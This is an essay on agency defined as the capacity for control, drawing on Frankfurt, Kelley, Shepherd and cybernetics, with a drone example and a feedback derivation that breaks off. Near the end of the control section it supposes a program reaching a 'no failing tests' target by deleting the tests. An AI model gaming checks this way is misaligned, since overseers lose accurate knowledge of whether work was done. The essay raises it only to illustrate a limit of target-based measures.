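# Agency as the Capacity for Control in Machines and Organisms

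## What is agency, and why define it by what a system can do?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than just have things happen to one, and an agent is anything with that capacity. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers all use the word but, as Quanta Magazine (2026) notes, they have no agreed definition. In the loosest sense, nearly everything is an agent, since acid acts on the metal it erodes and fire acts on a log. Debates about agency concern a narrower sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird act in a sense that a fire does not.

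Pairs of examples bring out the narrower sense. A person winks, or an eyelid twitches. A squirrel jumps off a tree, or somebody pushes it off. Kelley begins *A Control Theory of Action* with pairs like these, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives another, in which I raise my arm to reach a book or someone else lifts my wrist. The visible movement can be much the same in both cases, so something else must distinguish them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the task of explaining this difference "the problem of action" in a 1978 paper of that name.

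### The standard theory of action

The usual solution goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Both philosophers held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, you turn on a light and so alert a burglar. This single event is intentional under the description "turning on the light" and unintentional under the description "alerting the burglar". One intentional description is enough, so alerting the burglar is also something you did. If you had fallen against the switch in a dizzy spell, the event would not be intentional under any description, and you would not have acted.

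Davidson added the claim, which Anscombe did not share, that an agent's reasons cause the action. Suppose Larry wants a haircut and also likes cream soda, and he believes he can get both at the barber's. Either desire, together with the matching belief, would make sense of a trip there. If he goes only for the haircut, Davidson argued, that can only be because his desire for a haircut and his belief about how to get one caused the trip. The standard theory combines the two ideas by defining an action as behaviour that is intentional under some description and is caused in the right way by the agent's beliefs and desires. Many later versions also give intentions a causal role of their own.

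The theory fits adult humans reasonably well but other animals badly. Davidson thought that only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and that having this concept requires language. On his view, then, other animals cannot act intentionally. Since he defined all action in terms of intentional action, he seems committed to saying that a cat stalking a bird does not act. Few philosophers still defend this conclusion. Many instead credit animals with simpler beliefs and desires, or with goals in the form of images and motor patterns rather than sentences.

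That remedy is much less plausible for bacteria. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) attribute "minimal agency" to organisms this simple. A minimal agent is a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its interactions with them in line with a goal. It need not represent the goal mentally.

Machines raise a different difficulty for the standard theory, on which a machine can act only if it has something like beliefs and desires. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines the field as the study of agents that receive percepts and perform actions. Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* that they do not defend this premise, which the standard theory would require them to do. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett attribute beliefs and desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour,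 and they have no obvious reason to exclude machines. Realists about the mind require internal states with the right content, and nobody has shown to general satisfaction that artificial systems have them. Anyone who relies on the standard theory must therefore settle this old dispute before saying whether a program that repairs other programs has acted.

Defenders can reply that the theory describes only intentional agency and leaves room for simpler kinds. This reply is fair and removes any outright conflict with the bacterial case, but it leaves open what the simpler kinds are. Pacherie (2026) objects in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

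### Frankfurt's alternative: movement under guidance

The standard theory has trouble with human action too. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on a rope, and who believes that loosening his hold would do it. This belief and desire so unnerve him that his grip slackens. They have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not acted. The theory therefore requires that the belief and desire cause the movement "in the right way", and philosophers have spent decades trying to spell out what that means.

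Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, traces the difficulty to a lack of control. We don't call the climber's slip an action because he has lost control of his hands. Di Nucci admits that this intuition alone does not refute the causal theory, since a causal theorist may find another way to accommodate it. Some repairs to the theory require the movement to stay sensitive to new information, so that the climber would have let go differently if the rope had been stickier. These repairs make control a condition of action, which is more or less what the critics wanted.

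In his 1978 paper, Frankfurt argued that whether a person is acting depends on "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance". What caused the movements beforehand does not settle the question. He considered behaviour purposive when it is guided, meaning that a mechanism is ready to adjust its course to compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustment. Purposive behaviour is an action when the agent guides it, rather than a mechanism that we cannot identify with the agent. Sweating, for instance, compensates for the heat of a room, but it is not normally an action.

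An agent can guide a movement without ever adjusting it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never intervenes. The driver is still guiding the car, because he or she is prepared to intervene and could do so more or less effectively. Guidance therefore depends on what would happen if something went wrong. One smooth descent is poor evidence of guidance, since a driver asleep at the wheel might produce the same descent.

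Frankfurt's other well-known example is a spider. When a spider walks across a table, it directs the movements of its own legs. If a child ties strings to the legs and pulls them in the same pattern, the movements merely happen to the spider. Frankfurt held that a wink differs from a twitch in the same way. As the lecture notes *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* reconstruct his argument, spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the contrast in their case. If the contrast in humans is the same, intention cannot explain it there either.

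Both premises can be challenged. First, spiders may have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, a companion set of notes, illustrates this objection with a picture of a *Portia* spider stalking another spider. It also quotes a reply from the philosopher Denis Buehler, who thinks that many animals control their behaviour flexibly without conceptual intentions, and that spiders very likely have none. Second, a defender of the standard theory can deny that the two contrasts are the same and say that a walking spider only resembles a person who acts. Frankfurt's argument cannot rule out this position. But we can evidently distinguish what a spider does from what happens to it without knowing what it thinks, so control is worth studying apart from thought.

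### Four questions in one word

With adult humans, philosophers could take for granted that they were dealing with agents and ask only which movements were actions. With infants, bacteria and machines, as Wong observes, people must first ask whether the system can act at all. At that point the word "agency" tends to run four questions together:

- What can the system do? Which results can it bring about and hold to?
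- What does it want, if it wants anything, and are the goals its own?
- What does it understand about its situation and its behaviour?
- What can others hold it responsible for?

A system's abilities often don't match how much it wants or understands, or whether it can be held responsible. A guided missile can follow a target that swerves, but nobody thinks the missile wants or understands anything, or holds it responsible for what it does. A patient with near-total paralysis may want and understand as much as anyone but be able to do very little.

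The sharpest disputes are over understanding. Some philosophers object that a system without understanding cannot have reasons, and so cannot act. Luciano Floridi takes the opposite view. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, AI has separated successful agency from intelligence by solving problems and changing outcomes without understanding or intention. One can accept this separation without accepting the strong claim that AI has no understanding or intention, because we can ask what a system can do without deciding how much it understands.

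*Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that AI researchers often describe systems as agents without presupposing subjectivity or any robust moral responsibility. People outside the field may take the word to imply more. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) warns that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents, because blame can then shift from the developer to the neural network. If "agent" refers only to what a system can do, calling a model an agent does not relieve anyone of responsibility.

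The can-do notion of agency concerns only ability. On this notion, a system is an agent to the extent that it can control outcomes, whatever it feels, understands or is made of. Control means, roughly, bringing about a result and keeping to it when circumstances change. Control is easier to test for than beliefs, because people can disturb a system and see whether the result still comes about. But anyone who defines an agent as a being with a mind will object that this notion describes something other than agency. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda answers this objection for biology, arguing that agency there is a theoretical construct and was never meant as an analysis of the everyday word.

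### Basic terms

An ability is something a system can do in suitable circumstances, whether or not it is doing it now. Competence, which is more demanding, is reliable success at a kind of task across a stated range of circumstances. A beginner at darts has the ability to hit the bullseye, and may do so tonight, but isn't competent at it because they can't do it reliably. The range needs to be stated because nearly every competence fails in some circumstances.

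Goal-directedness is behaviour that tends toward an end state and corrects for disturbances along the way. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) follow the philosopher Ernest Nagel in giving it two marks, persistence and plasticity. Their example is a dung beetle rolling its ball of dung away from the pile before other beetles can steal it. Persistence is returning to a course toward a goal after being knocked off it, as the beetle does when stones or bushes briefly turn it back. Plasticity is reaching the same goal from different starting points, as the beetle does when it gets away from whichever side of the pile it starts on. Goal-directedness may not be enough for agency. Babcock and McShea count even a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed, but not as an agent.

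Feedback is one common way to achieve these ends. A system uses feedback when it measures the gap between the actual state and the target state and uses that gap to correct what it does next. Some purposive behaviour does not use feedback. In Kelley's example, a frog shoots its tongue at a fly in a single throw, whereas a leopard guides its attack from start to finish.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and an AI agent

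Three systems make good test cases because they differ in almost everything except that each, on the face of it, holds to a result.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches the heating on when the room is colder than that. If someone opens a window for a minute, the temperature drops and then recovers. The room reaches 20 degrees whether it starts cold or mild. The thermostat controls one quantity by one means, and a person chose the target.

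*Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) is a single-celled bacterium that lives in the gut. It has no nerves, and it swims by turning thin filaments called flagella. Although nobody gave it the goal of finding food, it tends to swim toward areas where food is more concentrated, which it finds by tracking changes in concentration as it moves.

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes many steps with software tools or a robot body to complete a task. Suppose a company asks one to rewrite an old payroll system in a modern programming language. The agent reads the existing files, divides up the work, writes new code and runs tests. When a test fails, it looks for the fault and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes such systems as ones for which people mostly specify the end goal, while the system forms the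 plans and sub-goals that lead to it.

Chai and Railton come close to saying that all three have one capacity in different degrees. They list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser extent: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning with self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva, which swims toward light and finds a place to anchor, gets "some title to being an agent", and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. A thermostat would sit near the bottom of such a scheme and the coding agent much higher. But seven dimensions do not add up to one scale, and Chai and Railton decline to rank agents on one. Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, would add another dimension, the unity of purpose that keeps a system from working against itself.

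Others define agency more narrowly, but they disagree about what to exclude. In *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), the philosopher Davoody Beni proposes that the single essential property of natural and artificial agents is the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. An ordinary thermostat has no such model, however well it holds the temperature, while a coding agent that works out what an edit would break arguably has one. Fulda excludes both machines because only systems with goals of their own qualify as agents, and the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derive from their designers. The bacterium still qualifies. Barandiaran and colleagues also exclude the machines, because their account of minimal agency requires a metabolism that maintains the agent. Kelley requires success by the agent's own standards and denies that even a hydra, a small pond animal with a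 simple net of nerves, genuinely acts. On that view, *E. coli* presumably does not act either.

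## What is control, and how much of it does a system have?

The rough definition of control as holding to a result when circumstances change is incomplete, because a lucky success can look just like a controlled one, and two systems that both succeed may differ greatly in how much control they have. Kelley offers conditions that separate control from luck, and Joshua Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, offers a way to measure control. Both philosophers mainly have people and other animals in mind, and their definitions use the words "aim" and "plan". Applying these definitions to thermostats requires working out what remains of them without those words.

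### Kelley's three conditions

On Kelley's theory, an action is a movement that the mover controls, where a movement is any change in an individual's body or mind. We can also control movements other than our own, as a driver controls the movement of a steering wheel. Whether someone controls a movement depends, as with intention, on how the movement is described. I may control a movement described as raising my arm but not the same movement described as knocking over a cup. Control also comes in degrees. A gymnast, for example, gains control over a backflip with practice.

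The controller must aim at the movement while it is happening. Someone who waves to a friend and accidentally bumps the steering wheel moves the wheel but does not control it. Aiming at something here means representing it as something to bring about. The representation need not be conscious or in words. A skilled golfer, for example, aims at details of the swing without being able to describe them. But the representation must belong to the controller and not merely to some subsystem, so that reaching the aim is a success for the controller. Kelley leaves open what makes a representation belong to someone.

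Success must also be more than an accident. If I intend to turn the wheel left and a strong wind turns it left, I have not controlled it. Kelley calls this requirement the modal condition because it concerns what would have happened in other possible circumstances. She illustrates it with two basketball players. One can make her free throw in colder air, when she is a bit tired, and indoors or outdoors, so her success is "circumstantially robust". The other can make many kinds of free throw, including off the backboard and off the front of the rim, but only in very precise circumstances. Kelley calls her success "content sensitive" because she would have made a different shot if she had aimed for it. Kelley holds that both players have significant control, but of different kinds.

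Machines can have either kind without the other. A thermostat with its dial stuck at 20 degrees may keep a room at 20 in any weather, but nobody can set it to another temperature. A thermostat with a working dial and a weak heater may keep the room at the chosen temperature on mild days but fail in freezing weather.

Besides an aim and reliable success, control requires what Kelley adds as an explanatory condition, that the aim must help explain the reliable success. Suppose your stomach gurgles after lunch and you form the aim of digesting. You will digest, and you would have done so in many slightly different circumstances, but you don't control your digestion because your aim plays no part in making it reliable.

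That condition is still too broad, as another of Kelley's examples shows. You intend to kick your leg. A mind-reading doctor notices and, wanting to fulfil your intention, taps your knee with a hammer. The doctor is skilled enough to have succeeded despite various obstacles. Your aim is part of the explanation for the kick, but the doctor controls it and you do not. Kelley therefore requires either that the explanation lie mostly in the controller's own body or mind, or that the controller be using something outside as a means. If you had known about the doctor and relied on the tap to kick, you and the doctor would both have controlled the kick.

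These conditions leave open how much control a system has. Kelley considers an unskilled darts player who aims at the bullseye and hits it. The throw is slightly content sensitive, because the player could have thrown the dart at the ground instead, but another attempt at the bullseye a moment later would have missed. Whether hitting the bullseye counts as an action depends on how much control the context requires. To apply such a threshold, we need a way to say how much control the player has.

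### Measuring control by success rates

Shepherd starts with the example of Frankie, a hopeless batter who, after watching an inspiring film, comes to believe that success only requires believing in oneself. He shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run and hits one. To find out how much control he had, we can hold his intention fixed and vary the other conditions slightly. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or his muscles might be slightly more tired. The share of these cases in which he hits a home run measures his control, and for Frankie it would be tiny.

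Shepherd's definition generalises this procedure. It uses the term "plan-state" for any mental state, such as an intention, that sets out something to be done and helps to bring it about. An agent's degree of control is relative to a plan-state and a set of circumstances. It equals the agent's success rate across the set, provided that the set is well selected and the plan-state helps to cause the behaviour in every case. The behaviour succeeds when it comes as close to the plan as some chosen standard requires. If it succeeds in *k* of *n* circumstances, the degree of control is *k*/*n*.

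Suppose Bill throws a dart at the bullseye in 100 circumstances. His dart hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and lands within five inches 82 times. His control is 0.11 by the strictest standard, 0.46 by the middle one and 0.82 by the loosest. Each figure is informative, and they do not conflict because they measure the same throws by different standards.

Shepherd also gives a version that holds only the goal fixed. Bill, now a professional, and Torrey, a recreational player, both want to hit the triple-twenty. Bill has a subtler plan, perhaps involving his stance and the position of his fingers. We can count how often each man hits the triple-twenty, whatever his plan. Comparing how faithfully each follows his own plan would miss the part of Bill's advantage that comes from having better plans. Holding only the goal fixed suits comparisons between systems that work in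 quite different ways.

Shepherd requires a "well selected" set of cases to be large enough that adding more would not change the result much. One home run and one miss would give Frankie a rate of 0.5, which is useless. Whoever picks the set must also state which factors stay fixed and which vary, and sometimes by how much or with what probability. In practice, testers can only sample such a set. If Bill's 100 throws are a random sample, 11 bullseyes are compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 19%.

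In *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, a review for the journal *Mind*, Carlotta Pavese points out a small error in the wording of Shepherd's definition. As written, it implies that an agent has no control at all if the theorist selects the circumstances badly, but a theorist's poor selection cannot take away Bill's control. Pavese corrects this by saying that an agent has a degree of control *relative to* a well-selected set of circumstances, which seems to be what Shepherd meant.

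### An example with two drones

An invented example illustrates why the choice of circumstances matters. Two control programs, Gentle and Brisk, must each hold the same model of drone near a fixed point in the air for one minute. Engineers test each program 100 times in calm air and 100 times in gusts, and count the successes under two standards.

| Conditions and standard | Gentle | Brisk |
|---|---|---|
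| Calm air, within half a metre | 98 | 88 |
| Gusts, within half a metre | 35 | 74 |
| Calm air, within one metre | 100 | 100 |
| Gusts, within one metre | 52 | 93 |

Gentle corrects weakly when the drone is off its mark, so the drone hardly wobbles in calm air but recovers too slowly from a gust. Brisk corrects strongly, which works better in gusts. But it also reacts to small errors in its position sensor, so in calm air the drone sometimes wobbles more than half a metre from the point. By the half-metre standard, Gentle has more control in calm air and Brisk has more in gusts. By the one-metre standard, the wobble no longer matters, and Brisk has at least as much control as Gentle in both conditions.

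Whether Brisk or Gentle has the higher average half-metre result depends on how many flights take place in gusty weather. With equal amounts of calm and gusty weather, Brisk averages 81% and Gentle 66.5%. If 90% of flights take place in calm air, Gentle averages 91.7% and Brisk 86.6%. The ranking switches when gusty flights make up about a fifth of the total. That proportion depends on where somebody intends to fly the drones, not on the programs.

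Shepherd generally opposes merging such results. He imagines an agent whose level of control is 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third. We could pool the sets and call the result the agent's basic level of control, but he thinks this often loses information by "muddling explanatory factors better kept distinct". The drones support his view, because their separate scores help an engineer see that Gentle is slow and Brisk is jumpy, while an average hides both faults. He accepts that pooling can be useful where factors interact, as they would if a gust were far more dangerous on a low battery.

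For Shepherd, then, control seems less like a single number than a many-dimensional chart of how well an agent does under each set of conditions, so there is often no clear answer to who has more control. Shepherd likewise argues in *The Contours of Control*, an earlier paper, that talk of one person's total control over their behaviour does not refer to anything precise.

Some comparisons are still justified. A buyer who knows the local weather can reasonably compute an average for it, and a program that did better under every condition would have more control however the conditions were weighted. But it is a mistake to treat an average for one mix of conditions as a fact about the program alone.

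### Succeeding by the wrong route

A success rate measures how much control an agent has, but even an expert can succeed by luck, so we also need to know when a particular success is an exercise of control.

In deviant causation, a mental state causes the result it represents, but by the wrong route. The standard example is Davidson's climber, who is so nervous at the thought of dropping the man he is holding that his grip slackens. Here the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the movement, but it can also go wrong after the movement. In another of Davidson's examples, which Shepherd retells, Jones shoots at a man and misses, but the noise scares a herd of pigs, which trample the man to death. Jones caused the death he intended, but he did not intentionally kill the man.

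Shepherd's answer builds on success rates. It starts from the actual situation in detail, including how anxious or rested the agent is, and considers the ways that situation might have varied. A success is not deviant if the plan was among its causes, the agent would normally do about as well across those variations, and the causal route behind the success usually leads to such a success when the agent takes it. Jones fails this test because a shot that misses widely hardly ever leads to pigs killing anyone. A drone would also fail it if its motors had died and a freak updraught happened to hold it in place.

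The climber case is less straightforward. In *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd, 2021), the text of a conference session, the philosopher Sarah Paul observed that many of the standard examples involve goals that are very easy to reach. Almost any tremor will make a climber let go of a rope or a man spill his martini. Nerves would then reliably lead to success, so Shepherd's account would classify these cases as non-deviant. Paul thinks something must have gone wrong here. Whether the movement is deviant seems to depend on whether the plan produced it by giving the agent a reason or by upsetting him.

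Shepherd accepted the implication for cases in which success is that easy. His book describes an angel balanced on the head of a pin that intends to fall and will do so however it moves. If the angel's plan is simply to fall, Shepherd counts the fall as non-deviant. But he denied that the familiar examples are like this. When we picture the martini case, we imagine that the man planned a more controlled spill, and the jittery one seems deviant by comparison. If the reason-giving and the unnerving sides of a plan led to the same behaviour in all slightly different circumstances, there would be no difference between them.

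Kelley is less strict and holds that the climber has some control over the drop. In Kelley's version, the climber intended to drop his partner. He would have become nervous and dropped his partner in a range of similar situations, and he would have held on if he had intended to. The explanation also lies within his body and mind. But he has only a little control over the drop, and none over when it happens. Whether the drop is an action depends on how much control we require.

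Kelley's point about timing suggests a practical test: we could ask the climber to let go at a signal. A calm climber can do so, but one who relies on trembling cannot, and we can find this out without settling why either of them let go. I find this more helpful than asking whether the original slip was deviant. The test will not satisfy people who think the difference lies in the climber's reasons. Lieke Asma (2023), in *From causation to conscious control*, argues that Shepherd has not distinguished control from mere causation. On the view Asma takes from Anscombe, the climber lacks practical knowledge of loosening his grip as he loosens it, and has to discover afterwards that he has let go. This plausibly describes a human climber, but it cannot help us tell a thermostat's successes from its flukes, since a thermostat presumably has no such knowledge in either case.

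Frost doubted that Shepherd had solved the problem of deviant causation. We may already need to know which cases are deviant in order to choose the relevant circumstances, which would make the definition circular. Shepherd replied that the right way to solve the problem is to understand how to move past it. He may be right, but that achieves less than he claims in the book. Di Nucci would abandon the causal theory and start from Frankfurt's notion of guidance.

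### High success rates without control

Pavese's most serious objection concerns successes that would have happened anyway. In one example, Alvin's father-in-law organises a huge lottery, and Alvin buys a ticket so as not to displease him. Alvin does not want the prize, and he plans to lose. He does lose. His plan helped cause him to buy the losing ticket, and he would have lost in nearly all similar circumstances, so by Shepherd's measure he has almost perfect control over losing. Pavese argues that if we are sure of anything about control, it is that nobody controls the outcome of a fair lottery.

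According to Pavese, Shepherd is willing to accept this kind of result, because he does not see what else reliable control could be besides a high propensity to succeed. Pavese would instead require knowledge. Nobody can know in advance that their ticket in a fair lottery will lose, however long the odds, so Alvin does not control his loss. Carter and Shepherd examine several theories that explain control in terms of knowledge and conclude that none works.

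The objection works against a success rate taken alone, but we can fix the measure without appealing to knowledge. We can compare how often the result occurs when a system is pursuing it with how often it occurs when the system is pursuing something else, or nothing. Once Alvin has bought a ticket, he almost always loses whether he hopes to lose or to win, so his aim makes no difference. Brisk keeps its drone within half a metre of the point in 74% of gusty trials. With the program switched off, the drone would fall and the figure would be about zero. This comparison extends Kelley's idea of content sensitivity, since we are checking whether the result depends on what the system is trying to bring about.

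The baseline for the comparison should leave out other controllers that are ready to step in. Suppose a surgeon operates while an equally good colleague stands by to take over. The surgeon controls the operation, even though the patient would probably have recovered without that surgeon. Kelley discusses a related case in which somebody stands ready to block your arm if anything changes, but never has to. The solution there is to consider what would happen without that person. Leaving out the colleague solves the surgeon's case in the same way.

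### Control over how, as well as whether

Even a success rate with a proper baseline does not show how a system succeeds. Mayr and Vetter (2023), in *Adaptive abilities*, object that philosophers have mostly explained abilities by asking whether people would succeed if they tried. Someone who gives a 45-minute talk controls more than whether to give it. A good speaker responds to the audience and drops material when time runs short. We would hesitate to credit a speaker with the full ability to give a talk if the decision to begin fixed everything that followed.

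Three archers illustrate the difference between exercising an ability and succeeding. Anna is an expert who does everything right, but a gust blows her arrow off course at the last moment. Bela is a complete novice who hits the target by coincidence. Charlie is a professional who is fooling around and moving at random when his arrow happens to hit. Mayr and Vetter conclude that only Anna exercised her ability, although she missed. Bela had no such ability, and Charlie didn't use his.

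On Mayr and Vetter's view, adaptivity distinguishes abilities from other dispositions. An agent with an ability keeps track of how things are going and is ready to adjust. They analyse an ability as a bundle of powers. Some of these, such as drawing a bow or shooting from a certain posture, contribute directly to the performance. Others, which they call "meta-powers", are powers to organise it by monitoring progress, holding back an impulse, breaking off, or weighing one goal against another. The two kinds must be connected. An archer who could shoot and could notice a change in the wind, but never adjusted her shooting in response, would lack the ability. An agent exercises an ability by using enough of these powers, and there is no sharp line for how many are enough.

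Mayr and Vetter present adaptivity as richer than Shepherd's repeatable success. For a single goal, I think the difference is smaller than they suggest. A tester can include circumstances that change partway through, such as a wind that shifts after the archer takes aim. Agents that don't monitor and adjust will tend to fail those tests, so most of the difference between Anna and Bela would show up in their success rates.

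When a system has several competing goals, its success rate at one of them doesn't show whether it can set that goal aside for another. Mayr and Vetter describe a compulsive birdwatcher who is highly adaptive in how he seeks out birds but looks for them even in a desert where there are none. Similarly, one drone might hold its position until its battery dies and it crashes, while another stops hovering in time to land. If we count only the minutes spent hovering, the drone that crashes may do better.

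Adaptivity also bears on what explains a success rate. Pavese objects that Shepherd can predict how skilled people will do in new situations, by including such situations in the set, but cannot explain why they succeed. For example, someone who knows what a screwdriver does can work out that a coin will also turn a screw. Shepherd agrees that something must explain the rates, and says that control is whatever package of causal properties produces them. Monitoring and adjustment are plausibly part of that package, and feedback is one way to build them into a machine. But some controlled movements, such as the tongue strike of Kelley's frog, do not need correction along the way.

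### Replacing the plan with a target state

These philosophers did not set out to describe thermostats. Kelley requires an aim that belongs to the controller, and doubts whether a heating system has one. Shepherd requires a plan-state that belongs to the agent as a whole rather than to a subsystem. Mayr and Vetter's list of meta-powers includes comparing the importance of one's goals. If all of this is essential to control, the can-do notion of agency depends on a theory of mind.

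Much of this account of control does not seem to require that the aim be a thought. We test whether success is circumstantially robust by holding the aim fixed and varying the conditions, which we can also do when the aim is the position of a dial. We test content sensitivity by changing the aim, and we can change a dial. The explanatory condition requires that whatever sets the goal be part of the reason why the result comes about reliably, and a thermostat's setting is part of the reason why a room stays at 20 degrees. A success rate requires only a standard of success, which a target temperature and a tolerance provide.

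Shepherd's own discussion allows for this replacement. He notes that engineers and biologists attribute control to a system when they can model its behaviour in terms of goal-states and processes that drive the system into them, and he describes their usage as similar to his own. Kelley quotes a remark of Dennett's that also allows for it: a controller must have desires, or something "like" desires, about the states of something else.

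We can define functional control without mental terms by replacing "plan" with "target state", meaning a state that some feature of the system specifies and that the system's workings tend to bring about and restore. A system controls a quantity to the extent that its own workings bring the quantity to the target, and back after disturbances, more often than would happen otherwise. As with Bill and the drones, the degree of control is meaningful only for a stated tolerance and set of circumstances.

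This definition excludes some things that merely end up in the same place each time. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point and returns after a push. But no feature of the marble specifies the bottom as its target, and it ends up there mostly because of the bowl's shape. An organism's target is harder to identify than a thermostat's, because an organism has no dial we can point to.

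The replacement also removes a difficulty that Pavese raises for Shepherd. Planning seems to be something we do. If everything we do requires control, and control requires a plan, then planning requires an earlier plan, and so on without end. Having a target state is not an action, so it does not start this regress. A thermostat, for example, does not have to do anything to be set to 20 degrees.

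Measuring control against a target state instead of a plan can miss flaws in how the target was reached, because a plan specifies means as well as ends, and a target state may specify only the end. Shepherd describes an agent who performs every step well but in the wrong order, and reaches the goal anyway. This performance is flawed as an execution of the plan, but it fully achieves the target. Similarly, a program whose target is to have no failing tests could reach it by deleting the tests. To count that as a failure, we would have to write limits on the means into the target.

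A larger drawback of the can-do notion is that success no longer has to matter to the system. Kelley writes about action that succeeds by the agent's own standards, and a sunflower that turns toward the sun need not have any. Paul notes that an emphasis on control brings out what paramecia, wasps, apes, humans and robots have in common, but that many philosophers of action care more about what sets humans apart, especially acting for reasons. Shepherd also says that a system with control in the engineers' sense may not be an agent. Under the can-do notion, however, that kind of control is agency, to whatever degree a system has it.

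## Do bacteria and machines control things in the same way?

The definition of functional control does not specify how a system reaches its target. Two systems could satisfy it by entirely different methods, and "control" might then be only a loose label for both. The case for a single capacity is much stronger if organisms and machines use the same mechanism. *E. coli* and a large class of industrial controllers both use a mechanism that engineers call integral feedback. The idea that animals and machines share this kind of mechanism is older than the evidence from bacteria.

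### Purpose defined by feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to define purpose without referring to what a thing is made of. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

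The paper divides behaviour into successively narrower classes. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock's movement is orderly but not purposeful, because it has no final condition. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if it is controlled along the way by the remaining distance from the goal, which is negative feedback. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves this way. A snake's strike is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for any correction. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs toward where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever attracts it.

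A machine that corrects too strongly overshoots in one direction, then further in the other, until it misses its goal. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the lower back of the brain, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. A shared failure is better evidence of a common mechanism than a shared success, because many mechanisms could bring a glass to a mouth but fewer would fail in this way.

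They held that the broad classes of behaviour were the same in organisms and machines, and that nobody had yet found a qualitative difference that would call for separate methods of study. They did not claim that the two are alike inside. Organisms consist largely of proteins and conduct electricity with ions, while the machines of 1943 were mostly metal and used electrons.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that their definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) pointed out that because they defined behaviour as any change of a thing relative to its surroundings, a motionless object surrounded by moving ones would be behaving. As Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, Taylor also argued that under their definition of purpose, a roulette wheel would become purposeful if someone added a weight to it, and so would a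 clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January. Another problem is that if a goal has to be an object in the surroundings, a person looking for a pin that isn't there has no goal.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. According to Nahas, they insisted that purpose must be "recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of whatever performs it. They accepted the example of the weighted wheel and put it, with the compass needle, in a new class of passive but purposeful behaviour. In their own example, quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sensors and controls guided it instead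 of a human driver.

The car is a persuasive example because we can test it. If the man turns, the car turns too. Taylor's clock fails the same kind of test, because its hands stay at three o'clock if we move them there. The definition of functional control therefore excludes the clock, but it covers the search for the missing pin, because it only requires something in the searcher to specify the target state.

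The weighted wheel is a harder case. It returns to its resting place after a push, and moving the weight changes where it rests, much as turning a dial would. Unlike the torpedo, the wheel has no part that measures how far it is from that place and releases energy accordingly. But that is a difference in structure, which Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted to leave out. We have to look at how the correction works to distinguish the wheel from the torpedo.

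### Proportional and integral feedback

Consider a heated room on a day when the temperature outside is 0 degrees. Let *y* be the room's temperature, *u* the heating, and *d* any other source of warmth, such as sunshine. In suitable units,

*dy/dt* = −*y* + *u* + *d*

The left side is the rate at which the temperature changes. The term −*y* represents heat loss to the outside, which is faster when the room is warmer. The temperature stops changing when the right side is zero, so the room settles at *y* = *u* + *d*. The target, *r*, is 20 degrees.

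Without feedback, someone could fix the heating at 20. The room would then settle at 20 degrees with no sunshine, but at 25 when *d* = 5.

Proportional feedback makes the heating proportional to the current gap, so that *u* = *k*(*r* − *y*), where *k* is the strength of the correction. The room then settles where 0 = −*y* + *k*(*r* − *y*) + *d*, which gives

*y* = (*kr* + *d*)/(1 + *k*)

With *k* = 4, the room settles at 16 degrees when *d* = 0 and at 17 when *d* = 5. The sunshine now changes the temperature by one degree instead of five, but the room never reaches 20, because with no gap there would be no heating and the room would cool again. A larger *k* makes the gap smaller without closing it. In real rooms, where sensors and heaters respond late, too large a *k* also produces the widening swings that Rosenblueth and colleagues described.

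Integral feedback uses the gap to set how fast the heating changes:

*du/dt* = *k*(*r* − *y*)

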